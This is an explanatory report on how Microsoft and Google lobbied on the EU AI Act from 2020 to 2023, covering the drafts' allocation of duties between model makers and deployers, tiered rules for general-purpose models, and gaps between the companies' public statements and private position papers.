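# Microsoft's and Google's positions and lobbying on the EU AI Act

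## What did the AI Act propose, and why did it matter to Microsoft and Google?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The text then needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet. They reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024. Microsoft and Google lobbied on it throughout. Both companies build AI systems and sell them to other businesses, and much of their argument with lawmakers was about whether the builder or the buyer should have to show that a system is safe.

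### Risk levels and duties

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set rules for uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and sorted those uses into four levels of risk. "Unacceptable risk" meant a ban, for instance on public authorities scoring people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour and then treating them worse in an unrelated context. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were legal but carried heavy duties. Chatbots were limited-risk, and their providers had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, carried no new duties.

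The draft could place the same technology at two risk levels, depending on who used it. Euronews (2021) reported that it classed all remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, as high-risk, but banned the police from using it. The exceptions were narrow, such as searching for a missing child, and required a judicial body's approval.

A system could qualify as high-risk if it was a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine or a medical device. Otherwise, it had to fall under Annex III, which listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, education, work and hiring, critical infrastructure such as the water supply, essential services such as welfare benefits and credit, policing, migration and border control, and the courts and the democratic process.

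The proposal placed most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission's original text, reprinted alongside Parliament's amendments in European Parliament (2023), listed what the provider of a high-risk system had to do before selling it. The provider had to manage the system's risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, design for logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needed a quality management system with written policies. After a conformity assessment, the provider signed a declaration and put the CE mark on the system. Once the system was sold, the provider had to keep logs, fix or recall the system if it broke the rules, and warn national authorities of risks.

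For most of the eight areas, providers would carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They would compare their quality system with the law, review their documentation, and confirm that their development process matched the documentation.

The draft's "user" was the organisation that used the system, such as an employer screening applicants with hiring software. Parliament later changed the term to the clearer "deployer". Users had far fewer duties than providers. They had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep the logs they controlled and report serious incidents. But anyone, including a user, who sold a high-risk system under their own name, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it took on the provider's duties. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer had those duties.

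### Systems without a single purpose

All of this depended on a system's "intended purpose", which the draft defined as the use the provider intended, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That definition works for hiring software but works badly for general-purpose AI, because its maker does not know in advance which uses will be high-risk.

Under the 2021 draft, a company that licensed a large language model and built a tool on it for ranking job applicants was the provider of a high-risk system. If the model's maker had never intended it for hiring, the maker arguably had no duties. The company was responsible for the training data and the model's robustness, but it could not fully meet these duties because it had never seen the data and could not inspect the model. If the duties moved to the maker, it could not fully meet them either, because it would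 have to assess risks across thousands of uses, most of them harmless and many of which it would never hear about.

### The drafts, April 2021 to December 2023

The Commission's proposal had no specific rule on general-purpose AI. The Council was first to take up the matter, in a partial text produced on 29 November 2021 by Slovenia, which held the six-month rotating presidency and so drafted the Council's version of the bill. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), favoured the model makers. Under a new Article 52a and an amended definition, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Whoever then put the system to a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, would count as the provider.

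France reversed this on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, which defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, its provider would have to meet the rules on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not those on logging and human oversight. The provider would check its own compliance and would have to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply.

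The French text also exempted providers from the duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. It exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether, which left the duties to larger ones, including Microsoft and Google.

The Czech presidency softened this in the autumn. The Council of the EU (2022) explained to national delegations that the presidency's September draft no longer applied the selected duties directly. Instead, the Commission would specify how they should apply in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. Ministers adopted that approach as the Council's position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) added that a consultation and a detailed impact assessment would have to precede the implementing act.

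According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states' representatives unanimously approved the text on 18 November and sent it on "without any changes". ChatGPT came out on 30 November, six days before the ministers met, so the ministers' position could not have been a reaction to it.

Parliament was slower, so ChatGPT did affect its debate. Its co-rapporteurs, the members who steered the file, were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. By March 2023, according to *Byte by byte*, an account of the negotiations by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, they wanted to class systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament dropped that idea, and the position it adopted on 14 June 2023 instead created a new category,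 the foundation model. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Parliament took this largely from a Stanford University paper. It kept a separate definition of a general-purpose AI system as one that can be used in and adapted to many applications it was not specifically designed for.

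A new Article 28b would have required providers of foundation models to show the authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have required providers of generative models to disclose that AI had produced the content and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Foundation models would not automatically have counted as high-risk, but when a customer built one directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider would have had to supply technical documentation and other reasonable help. Another new article would have freed start-ups and small companies from unfair contract terms imposed by larger suppliers of AI components, which mattered to any company selling AI on standard terms.

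The Council and Parliament both loosened the high-risk list as well. The Council's version exempted a system in one of the eight areas if its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant decision. Under Parliament's version, a provider that saw no significant risk could notify the authorities, who had three months to object.

The trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission that began in the summer, nearly broke down over foundation models. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts that Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's approach on 10 November 2023, and that the Council leaned towards codes of conduct instead. The Spanish presidency offered a compromise on 28 November. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), it pointed out that the Council had regulated general-purpose systems,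 while Parliament had regulated the underlying models before they are built into systems. Its merged text put limited duties on every "general-purpose AI model" and further duties on models with "systemic risk". A model could fall into the second group if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or because of its reach, with a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The last round of negotiations began on the afternoon of 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators agreed on the rules for general-purpose AI within the first 22 hours. They reached the overall deal, which included tiered rules for models, in the early hours of 9 December.

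### What the companies had at stake

Google built its own models and sold AI tools to businesses through its cloud division. It had rushed out a chatbot, Bard, after ChatGPT appeared. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Google told the Commission in private meetings that it was an "AI first company" with AI driving all its products. Duties on models would apply to Google directly, and duties on uses would apply wherever one of its products fell within a listed area.

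Microsoft was in the middle of the chain. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. It sold OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud and built them into its own products, such as the Bing search engine. So OpenAI could be the provider of a model, Microsoft the provider of a product running on it, and an Azure customer the provider of a hiring tool built on the same model. Moving duties up the chain would burden OpenAI and, in some versions of the rules, Microsoft itself, while moving them down would burden Microsoft's customers, who might then be less willing to buy.

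It is harder to judge how heavy the burden would have been. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher warned that if the May 2023 version of Parliament's text were already in force, models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market at once. A Stanford study from the same period found that providers largely fell short of Parliament's requirements. But many of the worst scores were for failing to disclose things like copyrighted training data and energy use, and a company can fix much of that by disclosing more.

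### Openings for lobbyists, and the evidence

A company can try to influence an EU law long before there is a draft. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the AI Act to a white paper of 19 February 2020 and a subsequent public consultation, which companies could answer. While the Commission drafts a law, lobbyists seek meetings with commissioners, their private offices and the officials writing it. In the Council, lobbyists work through national governments. Eighteen governments sent written contributions before the Slovenian draft, and a government can pass on wording a company has suggested. In Parliament, the few offices that matter most are those of the rapporteurs and the "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow the file for the other political groups.

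The public has less access to trilogues than well-staffed companies do. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the negotiators' own four-column format, with its preferred wording in the column meant for the agreed text. Companies can also lobby on implementing acts and technical standards after a law is finished.

Some of the evidence for what Microsoft and Google wanted comes from their published statements, such as blog posts and consultation responses. These are easy to date and quote, but the companies wrote them for the public and could leave out demands they preferred to make in private. Position papers sent to officials are more revealing because they often contain the exact amendments a company wanted. Official minutes cover what lobbyists told the Commission in meetings, but they are officials' summaries and can leave out much of what was said.

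Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the position papers and minutes through freedom-of-information requests to the Commission and to governments, including Sweden's. Such requests don't oblige members of Parliament to disclose what lobbyists told them, so the record of lobbying in Parliament is thin and depends on what members volunteer.

The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU law, so it has a strong incentive to pick out the most damaging passages. It has petitioned with the German organisation LobbyControl for an end to secrecy in trilogues, and it cites the exclusion of tobacco companies from lobbying as a lesson for dealing with large technology firms. It also published the Swedish documents in full, so others can check its quotations.

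Its inferences need more care than its quotations. For example, the group writes that the Council's decision to defer the rules on general-purpose AI "came after an intense push by Big Tech". The documents can establish that the push came first, but not that it caused the decision, and governments had their own motives. The Council of the EU's stated reason was that an implementing act would leave the member states "the final say".

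## What did the two companies ask for before ChatGPT?

Microsoft and Google both told the EU that they supported rules for AI. They wanted most of the duties for a high-risk use to fall on the organisation that chose the use, and few on the company that supplied the technology. That position changed little between 2020 and the autumn of 2022, but it became much more specific once the Council started drafting rules for general-purpose AI.

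### Replies to the white paper

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 suggested new rules for AI in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, energy and transport. Microsoft replied in June. In *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, Klynge commended the Commission on Microsoft's behalf for proposing a framework for high-risk AI. He asked it to specify which requirements applied to developers, deployers and end-users, and to give each duty to whoever was best placed to meet it. He wrote that developers should be open about the limits and risks of their systems, and that if they weren't, the law should compel them to be, at least for high-risk uses.

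Google was less keen than Microsoft on a new law. Foo, a Reuters reporter, wrote in May 2020 that Google had urged the EU in a 45-page submission to govern AI with the laws it already had and fill any gaps with rules that built on them. Google opposed requirements on training data, which it said would clash with privacy and copyright law, and wanted to keep the existing liability rules.

Google's public summary, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, was friendlier. The company welcomed the "proportionate, risk-based approach" but asked for a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high risk. It wanted existing regulatory reviews to cover AI. Where no such review existed, which Google thought would be rare, companies would assess their own systems against official guidance, perhaps with further checks after launch.

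Like Google, Microsoft's Klynge wanted the EU to rely on existing law "as much as possible". The companies differed mainly over what to do where it fell short. Microsoft accepted a new framework for high-risk AI, while Google preferred to fill the gaps in existing law.

### Microsoft's restaurant

Microsoft contacted the Commission within days of the April 2021 proposal. In an email of 26 April that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, the company asked for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front" and about where the Act left Europe relative to the United States and China. In July its lobbyists spoke to Roberto Viola of the Commission department overseeing the draft. The Observatory cites this exchange as an example of Microsoft arguing that the Act would hurt start-ups and small firms. But the passage it quotes from the minutes mentions only a discussion of "the possible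 impact on start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) and does not identify who said what.

Microsoft made its clearest public argument in *A Balancing Act*, a blog post from October 2021. The post gives the example of a restaurant that uses a text-analysis service to find positive feedback in customer reviews, where a few errors would do little harm. The restaurant then uses the same service to scan CVs for key words and shortlist job applicants. A mistake can now keep someone from getting a job, and the draft Act treated the screening of applicants as high-risk. The software's supplier may never learn about this second use. Microsoft wrote that suppliers "frequently have no visibility" of how customers deploy these services.

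The draft handled this case badly. It treated a user who repurposed a high-risk system as its provider, but a general text-analysis service wasn't high-risk to begin with. The supplier could say it had never intended the service for hiring, and the restaurant could say it had only bought software.

Microsoft wanted to fix this by adding a role to the Act, the "deployer", who would be responsible for implementing AI systems. In the example, the restaurant would be the deployer and would have to protect the applicants because it decided to screen them. Microsoft also wanted the main text to recognise "technology suppliers", who appeared only in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The company accepted that suppliers should test their systems, be transparent about them and have governance procedures, but did not say in the post which of these should be legal duties.

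Microsoft's second request was that the Act place responsibility for monitoring after sale "closest to its uses". The restaurant knows who applied and who made the shortlist, so it can notice if the tool keeps dropping good candidates. The supplier sees, at most, the text going in and the results coming out. This is a good reason to have the restaurant monitor the tool, but a weaker one for excusing the supplier from monitoring it too. A restaurant with 40 applicants a year has too few cases to detect a modest bias against older applicants, for example, but a supplier that collected reports from thousands of customers could find it quickly.

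That only works if the reports reach the supplier. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes such a gap in the adopted law. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and report serious incidents, but the makers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duties after release. The Act also doesn't require those makers and downstream companies to share information about serious incidents with each other.

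Finally, Microsoft asked for requirements based on outcomes and processes. It complained that many of the draft's requirements were prescriptive or written for specific scenarios, so they might work for some systems and be useless for others. For the CV tool, an outcome rule might forbid it from rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men, and a process rule might require regular tests for this. Either rule would let the company choose its method. Such rules adapt better to new technology, but they are harder to enforce because a regulator has to judge whether the company's method was good enough.

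### Google on discrimination and liability

Google had made a similar argument in private in March 2021, a month before the proposal came out. Fanta's *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination* reported on minutes that the German news site netzpolitik.org had obtained under the EU's freedom-of-information law. When Commission officials asked how the responsibilities of AI providers and users should differ, Google's lobbyists replied that users should "bear the obligation not to discriminate" and should have to make sure they understood a system and used it lawfully. "Users" here almost certainly meant organisations such as employers, as it did in the Commission's draft, rather than members of the public.

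The lobbyists added that "risks should not be over-emphasized" and that regulators should consider the cost of not using AI. When officials asked about software that recognises emotions, they called its use in job interviews "highly sensitive" and said it would need strong safeguards.

When Fanta asked Google about the minutes, the company replied that it took guarding against discriminatory systems "incredibly seriously". A spokesperson added that businesses and public bodies had a responsibility not to build technology that discriminates or might do so. This doesn't strictly contradict the minutes, since a company can accept a responsibility and still oppose making it a legal duty. But the public statement focused on the people who build AI, while the lobbyists had talked about the people who use it.

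Google also warned the officials that a planned law on AI liability could create "disincentives to innovation". In its written comments, *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, it called the current framework "fit for purpose" and strict liability "unnecessary". Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The two requests reinforce each other. If the restaurant has the duty not to discriminate, and an applicant who sues the supplier has to prove fault, the supplier faces little legal risk under either law.

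Google thought the risk-based approach struck "an appropriate balance", Williams reported in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI* (New Statesman, mid-2022). Like Microsoft, it asked for a separate class of "deployers". Google said it would be happy to provide information to show that deployers were complying, but its obligations would have ended there. This account is secondhand because a search did not find Google's own written feedback on the 2021 proposal.

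### General-purpose AI in 2022

Until the spring of 2022, the companies had little reason to object to how the Act treated general-purpose AI. The Commission had not mentioned it, and the Slovenian text had exempted it. In April, Marian Croak, the Google vice president in charge of responsible AI, spoke at a Politico summit that Google sponsored. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's co-rapporteurs, was also on the programme. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Croak argued that general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules. The words it quotes are milder. She said that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" needed to be clearer. The quotation alone doesn't establish the Observatory's reading, but that reading is probably right, given what Google wrote three months later.

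After France published its text in May, Google's objections became blunt. It told the Commission that the proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. This was an exaggeration, because the French text gave Google only some of the high-risk duties. A company that built a hiring tool on Google's model would still have had duties of its own.

Google explained its reasoning in a paper to the Commission dated 11 July 2022. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes the paper, in which Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk" because they have no specific intended purpose. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google also thought the rules on data governance, human governance and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". If Google meant human oversight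 by "human governance", France had already left that requirement out of its May text.

The French text also exempted companies that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. When the Commission pointed out a similar exemption, Google was concerned about it, according to minutes that the Observatory cites. The Observatory doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that Google would have had to turn away every customer in hiring, credit or education to qualify.

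Microsoft's best-known statement from this period is the letter telling the Czech presidency there was "no need" for the Act to treat general-purpose AI separately. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) went to three Czech ministers on 7 November on behalf of the confederation's AI platform and a group of companies and academics. Perrigo correctly describes it as an industry-group letter that Microsoft co-signed, while the Observatory wrongly presents it as Microsoft's own. The letter is good evidence of what Microsoft was willing to endorse, but the wording may be someone else's.

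The signatories wanted to keep the Commission's original approach. They argued that a company could not meet any of the high-risk requirements unless it knew what its tool was for. They said that whoever gave the system its purpose should become the provider, and that the direct legal duties should fall on deployers, meaning anyone who implements AI for a high-risk use or offers the finished product to consumers. That would include a small software firm selling a hiring tool as well as the employer using it.

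The signatories wanted deployers to get help from model makers through contracts. They reasoned that model makers already had a commercial interest in helping their customers, so the law could encourage cooperation but "shouldn't" require it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2020 view that the law should compel developers to be transparent about high-risk uses if they didn't do so voluntarily.

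In the letter, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic and its co-signatories also asked for a narrower definition of high-risk systems. They thought the Council's exemption for "purely accessory" output was too limited, and wanted a system to count as high-risk only if its output "significantly determines" what a person does or decides. They argued that adequate human involvement was enough to avoid significant risk. In hiring, that depends largely on when the human gets involved, because a manager can interview everyone on a shortlist without ever meeting the applicants the software left off it.

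### Who should comply?

Both companies based their requests on the largely true claim that a supplier cannot see every use of its product. The Czech letter's signatories said one general-purpose tool could have "hundreds to thousands" of applications, and it would be wasteful to require a model maker to prepare for all of them as though each were a hiring tool.

The claim is a good argument for giving deployers the duties that depend on how a system is used. Only the restaurant knows that it is screening CVs, so only the restaurant can recognise that the high-risk rules apply and make sure a person reviews the results. The claim also counts against the view of Benifei, who told Williams that general-purpose systems should meet all of the Act's requirements.

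But a model maker can still meet some requirements without knowing who its customers are. It can describe its training data, protect its model from hackers and test for common kinds of bias. Other requirements, such as accuracy, are harder to meet without knowing how the system will be used, because how accurate it needs to be depends on the job.

In a statement to the German parliament, Muller defended getting around this by covering only uses that are "reasonably foreseeable". Under the text that EU ministers adopted in December 2022, model makers similarly had to read "intended purpose" as the possible use of their system in a high-risk area. The Czech letter's signatories had objected that foreseeable misuse is hard to predict even for a system with one purpose. That may be true of obscure uses, but the objection is not convincing for CV screening, which Microsoft had foreseen and mentioned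 in a blog post.

The main argument against the companies is that the deployer often can't do what the law would require. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that small deployers "in all likelihood had neither the legal nor practical ability" to inspect the model or fix it. If the restaurant found that the service marked down women's CVs, it could stop using the service or read the CVs itself, but it couldn't retrain the model. This supports making the model maker responsible for the quality of the training data and for testing and repairing the model.

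Google's offer to share information would have helped with inspection but not repair, and even the help with inspection was uncertain. Edwards pointed out that the French text let model makers withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which she thought "could pretty much render this duty non-existent".

Contracts have a similar weakness. The Czech letter's signatories compared deployers to manufacturers, who routinely make their suppliers promise to help with compliance. A car maker can do this because it is usually bigger than its suppliers. A restaurant has no such power over Microsoft, although a large bank might.

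The signatories suggested giving deployers a legal right to demand a written agreement, but only if the developer had consented to its system being used for a high-risk purpose. A developer that had not consented would have no obligations to the deployer. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found the same flaw in the Council's approach, which would let model makers "shield themselves from responsibility" by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions.

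Both sides claimed to be protecting small firms. Industry groups argued that duties on models would make AI tools more expensive or keep them off the market, while Mozilla argued that duties on deployers would hit small companies hardest. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of a technology trade association, told Williams that conformity would cost €100,000 to €300,000 for one piece of AI software, according to some estimates. She was arguing against rules for general-purpose AI, and her members had an interest in a high number. But if the estimates are right, they are also a strong argument against making small deployers responsible for conformity.

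If 50 small firms built hiring tools on the same model at €100,000 each, they would spend €5 million, part of it on 50 separate attempts to test a model that none of them can see inside. The model maker could do that testing once and spread the cost over all its customers. The rest of the work, such as checking how each tool ranks real applicants, would still differ for every firm. Cost is therefore a reason to move the shared testing to the model maker, but not the rest.

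Human oversight is harder to assign. Edwards said it would be "an extremely tough duty" for the maker of a general-purpose model, which isn't there when an employer decides whom to interview. She added that deployers can't do much on their own either, since a manager can only sensibly overrule a ranking if the software gives some sign of how it was produced. The model maker would have to build that in, and the employer would have to give the manager the time and authority to use it.

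## How did their positions change after ChatGPT?

At the end of 2022, both companies still wanted the Act to place few legal duties on the makers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft's position shifted earlier and further than Google's. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was publicly proposing licences for the most powerful models, though it asked for much less regulation when it lobbied on the Act itself.

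### Microsoft between March and May 2023

Microsoft didn't change its position straight away. In March 2023, it told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. That month, members of Microsoft's ethics team met Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP. She told the Observatory that they had pushed for voluntary commitments rather than mandatory ones.

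On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a blueprint for AI law with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. It divided the industry into layers, with applications at the top and "highly capable" foundation models and the datacentres that run them below. Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough for applications, such as a bank's tool for deciding on mortgages, since a bank may not discriminate whether or not it uses AI. It wanted new laws for both the models and the datacentres, with licences and a new regulator.

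To get a licence, a developer would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have the model tested extensively by "internal and external experts". Datacentre operators would need their own licence. In sensitive cases they would also have to check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

This was close to the reverse of what Microsoft had told the Commission in March. The difference in audience may explain some of the change. In *Microsoft*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2023) described the plan as a proposal for the United States, which had no general AI law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing a week earlier, and Microsoft said it endorsed his call. In Europe, Parliament's committees had backed duties on foundation models earlier in May.

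In a policy paper published the same week, Google called for existing regulators to update their rules for AI but, as Kahn pointed out, did not go as far as asking for a new agency.

Kahn also raised the worry that large companies could use licensing to keep out competitors. Anyone can download an open-source model, so its developer can't check who the customers are. Microsoft sells access to models through its own cloud, so it could check its customers fairly easily. Microsoft wrote that a licensed datacentre wouldn't have to belong to a big cloud company, but such a company would find the licence easiest to get.

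### Smith's five points in Brussels

Smith brought the blueprint to Brussels on 29 June, two weeks after Parliament adopted its position. In the accompanying text, *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), he compared each of his five points with the Act.

| Smith's point | What he proposed | Compared with the draft Act |
|---|---|---|
| Build on government safety frameworks | Public bodies buying high-risk AI could demand third-party audits against international standards | Went further, since the draft let most providers assess themselves |
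| Safety brakes for critical infrastructure | Operators would build in a way to stop the system, test it regularly, and use only licensed datacentres | The draft required human oversight but had no datacentre licences |
| Rules for each layer of the technology | Duties for "highly capable foundation models" and datacentre operators, with customer checks | Went further on datacentres and customers, but covered fewer models than Parliament's text |
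| Transparency and research access | People should know when they are dealing with an AI, and academics should get more computing power | The disclosure duty was already in the draft |
| Public-private partnerships | Companies and governments would use AI to defend democracy, teach skills and help the environment | Not a proposal for legal duties |

Smith mostly didn't ask the EU to legislate the ideas that went beyond the Act. He noted that the Act didn't expressly require companies to check their customers, and offered to help Microsoft's customers do so anyway. In Brussels, he proposed including licences for models in a voluntary code that the G7 countries would agree on and then write into their national systems. Pitchers reported in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind* that Smith told Euronews he expected the code to become mandatory, "and that will be a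 good thing", but wanted to get it right first.

Smith wrote that it was important to attach obligations to powerful AI models, which Microsoft had not said in its earlier lobbying on the Act. He also repeated the company's older argument that whoever is closest to a decision about design, deployment or use should be responsible for it.

### What Microsoft told governments in the autumn

During the trilogues, both companies sent position papers to the member states. The Observatory's account is the source for Microsoft's papers.

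In September, Microsoft complained that the Council's approach would wrongly class many general-purpose systems as high-risk. It preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" of placing duties on foundation models. This was a shift, since Microsoft had co-signed a letter ten months earlier opposing any separate treatment of general-purpose AI. The new position may also have suited Microsoft commercially, because duties on foundation models would fall first on OpenAI, while the Council's duties on general-purpose systems could reach products that Microsoft sold under its own name.

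Microsoft then asked for changes to make the duties Parliament had proposed "feasible". It wanted to remove the references to independent experts, whom Parliament wanted to help assess a model's risks. It also wanted to exempt models "that are not placed on the market". The exemption would have covered a company experimenting with a model in its own laboratory. Depending on the wording, it might also have covered a company that ran its model inside its own products but never sold it separately.

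By October the Spanish presidency was working on a three-tier compromise, which Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, summarised and criticised in a statement. All foundation models would have some transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, identified by the amount of computation used in training, would have more. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with many registered users.

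On 13 October Microsoft sent governments an "updated position", asking for the Act to cover "only the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". The Observatory points out that the press first reported the tiered plan on 17 October, and concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

That is plausible, because the Council of the EU recorded that the presidency had consulted national delegations between 4 and 12 October on possible compromises, so officials from 27 governments could have told the company. But the request doesn't prove it, because Smith had already publicly called in June for duties on a "defined class of highly capable foundation models".

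The Observatory treats the request as another attempt to escape regulation. Granting it would certainly have freed Microsoft's smaller models. But The Future Society, a policy organisation, estimated that about ten providers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, would fall into the top category, so Microsoft was asking for a law that would still apply to its most important products.

There was also an independent case for exempting smaller models. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every duty on every provider could strengthen leading companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

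### Google and the crash test

Google asked for less regulation than Microsoft did. In early September it wrote that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". This would exempt even the most powerful model when it ran a general chatbot, and a weaker model even when it was used in a hiring tool, although the company selling the tool would still have duties.

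The Observatory also obtained and published Google's October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), but describes it inaccurately. It writes that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. Google actually wanted them to reject the tier for "general purpose systems at scale", which would have caught products with many users, and few companies have more users than Google.

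Google argued that the number of users is a poor measure of risk. Millions of people might use a system for trivial tasks, while a system with a handful of users could do great damage if those users made decisions in a critical sector. But Google conceded that known risks might become more likely to cause harm as more people used a system. That is a fairly big concession, since a fault in a product with 100 million users can hurt far more people than the same fault in a product with a thousand.

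Google also objected to classifying models by training computation. It gave the example of two models trained with the same amount, one with carefully checked data and constant safety testing and the other with neither, and said a threshold would treat them alike. But the threshold was meant to select models for closer scrutiny, which would reveal which developer had been careful. Google had a better argument that a threshold would miss some capable models, since small models such as Mistral 7B were already performing surprisingly well and new training methods kept reducing the computation needed.

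Google wanted to judge models by their performance in tests. "Think of crash tests for cars instead of assessing details of their production", it wrote. The comparison is awkward for Google, which in the same paper called a requirement to test products before launch, or continuously afterwards, disproportionate. In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of car until a public authority has approved it, and crash tests are part of that approval. Google also opposed compulsory testing by outsiders and thought companies should disclose how they had looked for weaknesses but not what they had found.

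Some of its reasons were practical. Such tests had no agreed standards, qualified testers were scarce, and a tester who worked for several companies might learn the secrets of each. Publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can also help attackers. None of these is a reason to keep a regulator from seeing the results in confidence.

Google admitted that suitable performance tests barely existed. It was therefore asking negotiators to replace a crude measure they could use immediately with a better one that nobody had yet worked out. Microsoft had faced the same problem in its May blueprint and suggested starting with a measure of computation, then switching to one of capability "in short order".

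If negotiators insisted on an extra tier, Google would accept one based on performance. Voluntary codes would determine which models it covered, how to assess their risks and how developers should address those risks.

Google's public message that autumn was much more general. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, spoke at the European Business Summit on 28 November, eight days before the last round of negotiations began. "The race should be for the best AI regulations, not the first AI regulations", he said, according to the transcript in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (2023). He asked for risk-based rules that built on existing ones, and for legal frameworks that had "passed competitiveness checks".

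Walker also named the AI Act among several government efforts that encouraged him. He didn't mention the tiers or outside testing. His comments were close to Google's position in 2020, when it asked the EU to fill gaps in existing law. His remark that the biggest risk might be missing out on AI's potential also echoed what Google's lobbyists had told the Commission in private in 2021.

### Public promises and private requests

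Microsoft's public and private positions conflict most clearly over independent experts. In the May blueprint, it wanted external experts to test powerful models before release, and it cited tests of GPT-4 by "qualified third-party experts" as evidence that the model couldn't evade human control. In September, it asked to remove independent experts from Parliament's text. Microsoft could have argued that it supported outside testing but wanted to choose the testers, or that Parliament's wording was unworkable. The passages the Observatory quotes contain no such explanation.

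It is less clear whether positions on transparency changed. The draft Act required that people be told when they were talking to a machine, and that anyone using AI to make deepfakes disclose it. In June, Smith wrote that users should know when they were interacting with an AI and that AI-generated content should be easy to identify. "We fully support this", he added.

According to the Observatory, Microsoft later argued that the transparency rules, including the duty to tell people they were dealing with an AI, should apply only to "image, audio and video". Google wanted to limit them to "deep fakes". The Observatory concludes that this would have exempted ChatGPT and many other chatbots. If so, Microsoft was opposing a rule its president had just endorsed.

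But the Observatory quotes only those few words, and they fit a rule about labelling content better than a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. If Microsoft meant only labelling, the conflict is milder. Smith had singled out audio-visual fakes as a concern, and the labelling service that Microsoft was developing covered images and videos. Text is also harder to label, because anyone can copy it without the label. However, Smith had not limited his statement that generated content should be easy to identify to audio-visual content.

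In its October paper, Google said it strongly supported tools for identifying AI-generated content, but wanted their use to remain voluntary until the technology improved.

On copyright, neither company seems to have broken a public promise. Both wanted to remove Parliament's requirement for a public summary of copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called "unnecessary and difficult to implement". A summary is much easier to produce than a complete list, which would be very hard to compile because copyright protects most recent writing automatically and a model may train on hundreds of billions of words. Authors and publishers could also have used the summary to learn whom to sue, and both companies were already facing copyright lawsuits.

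Google kept up the objection after the law passed. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it was still worried about "departures from EU copyright law".

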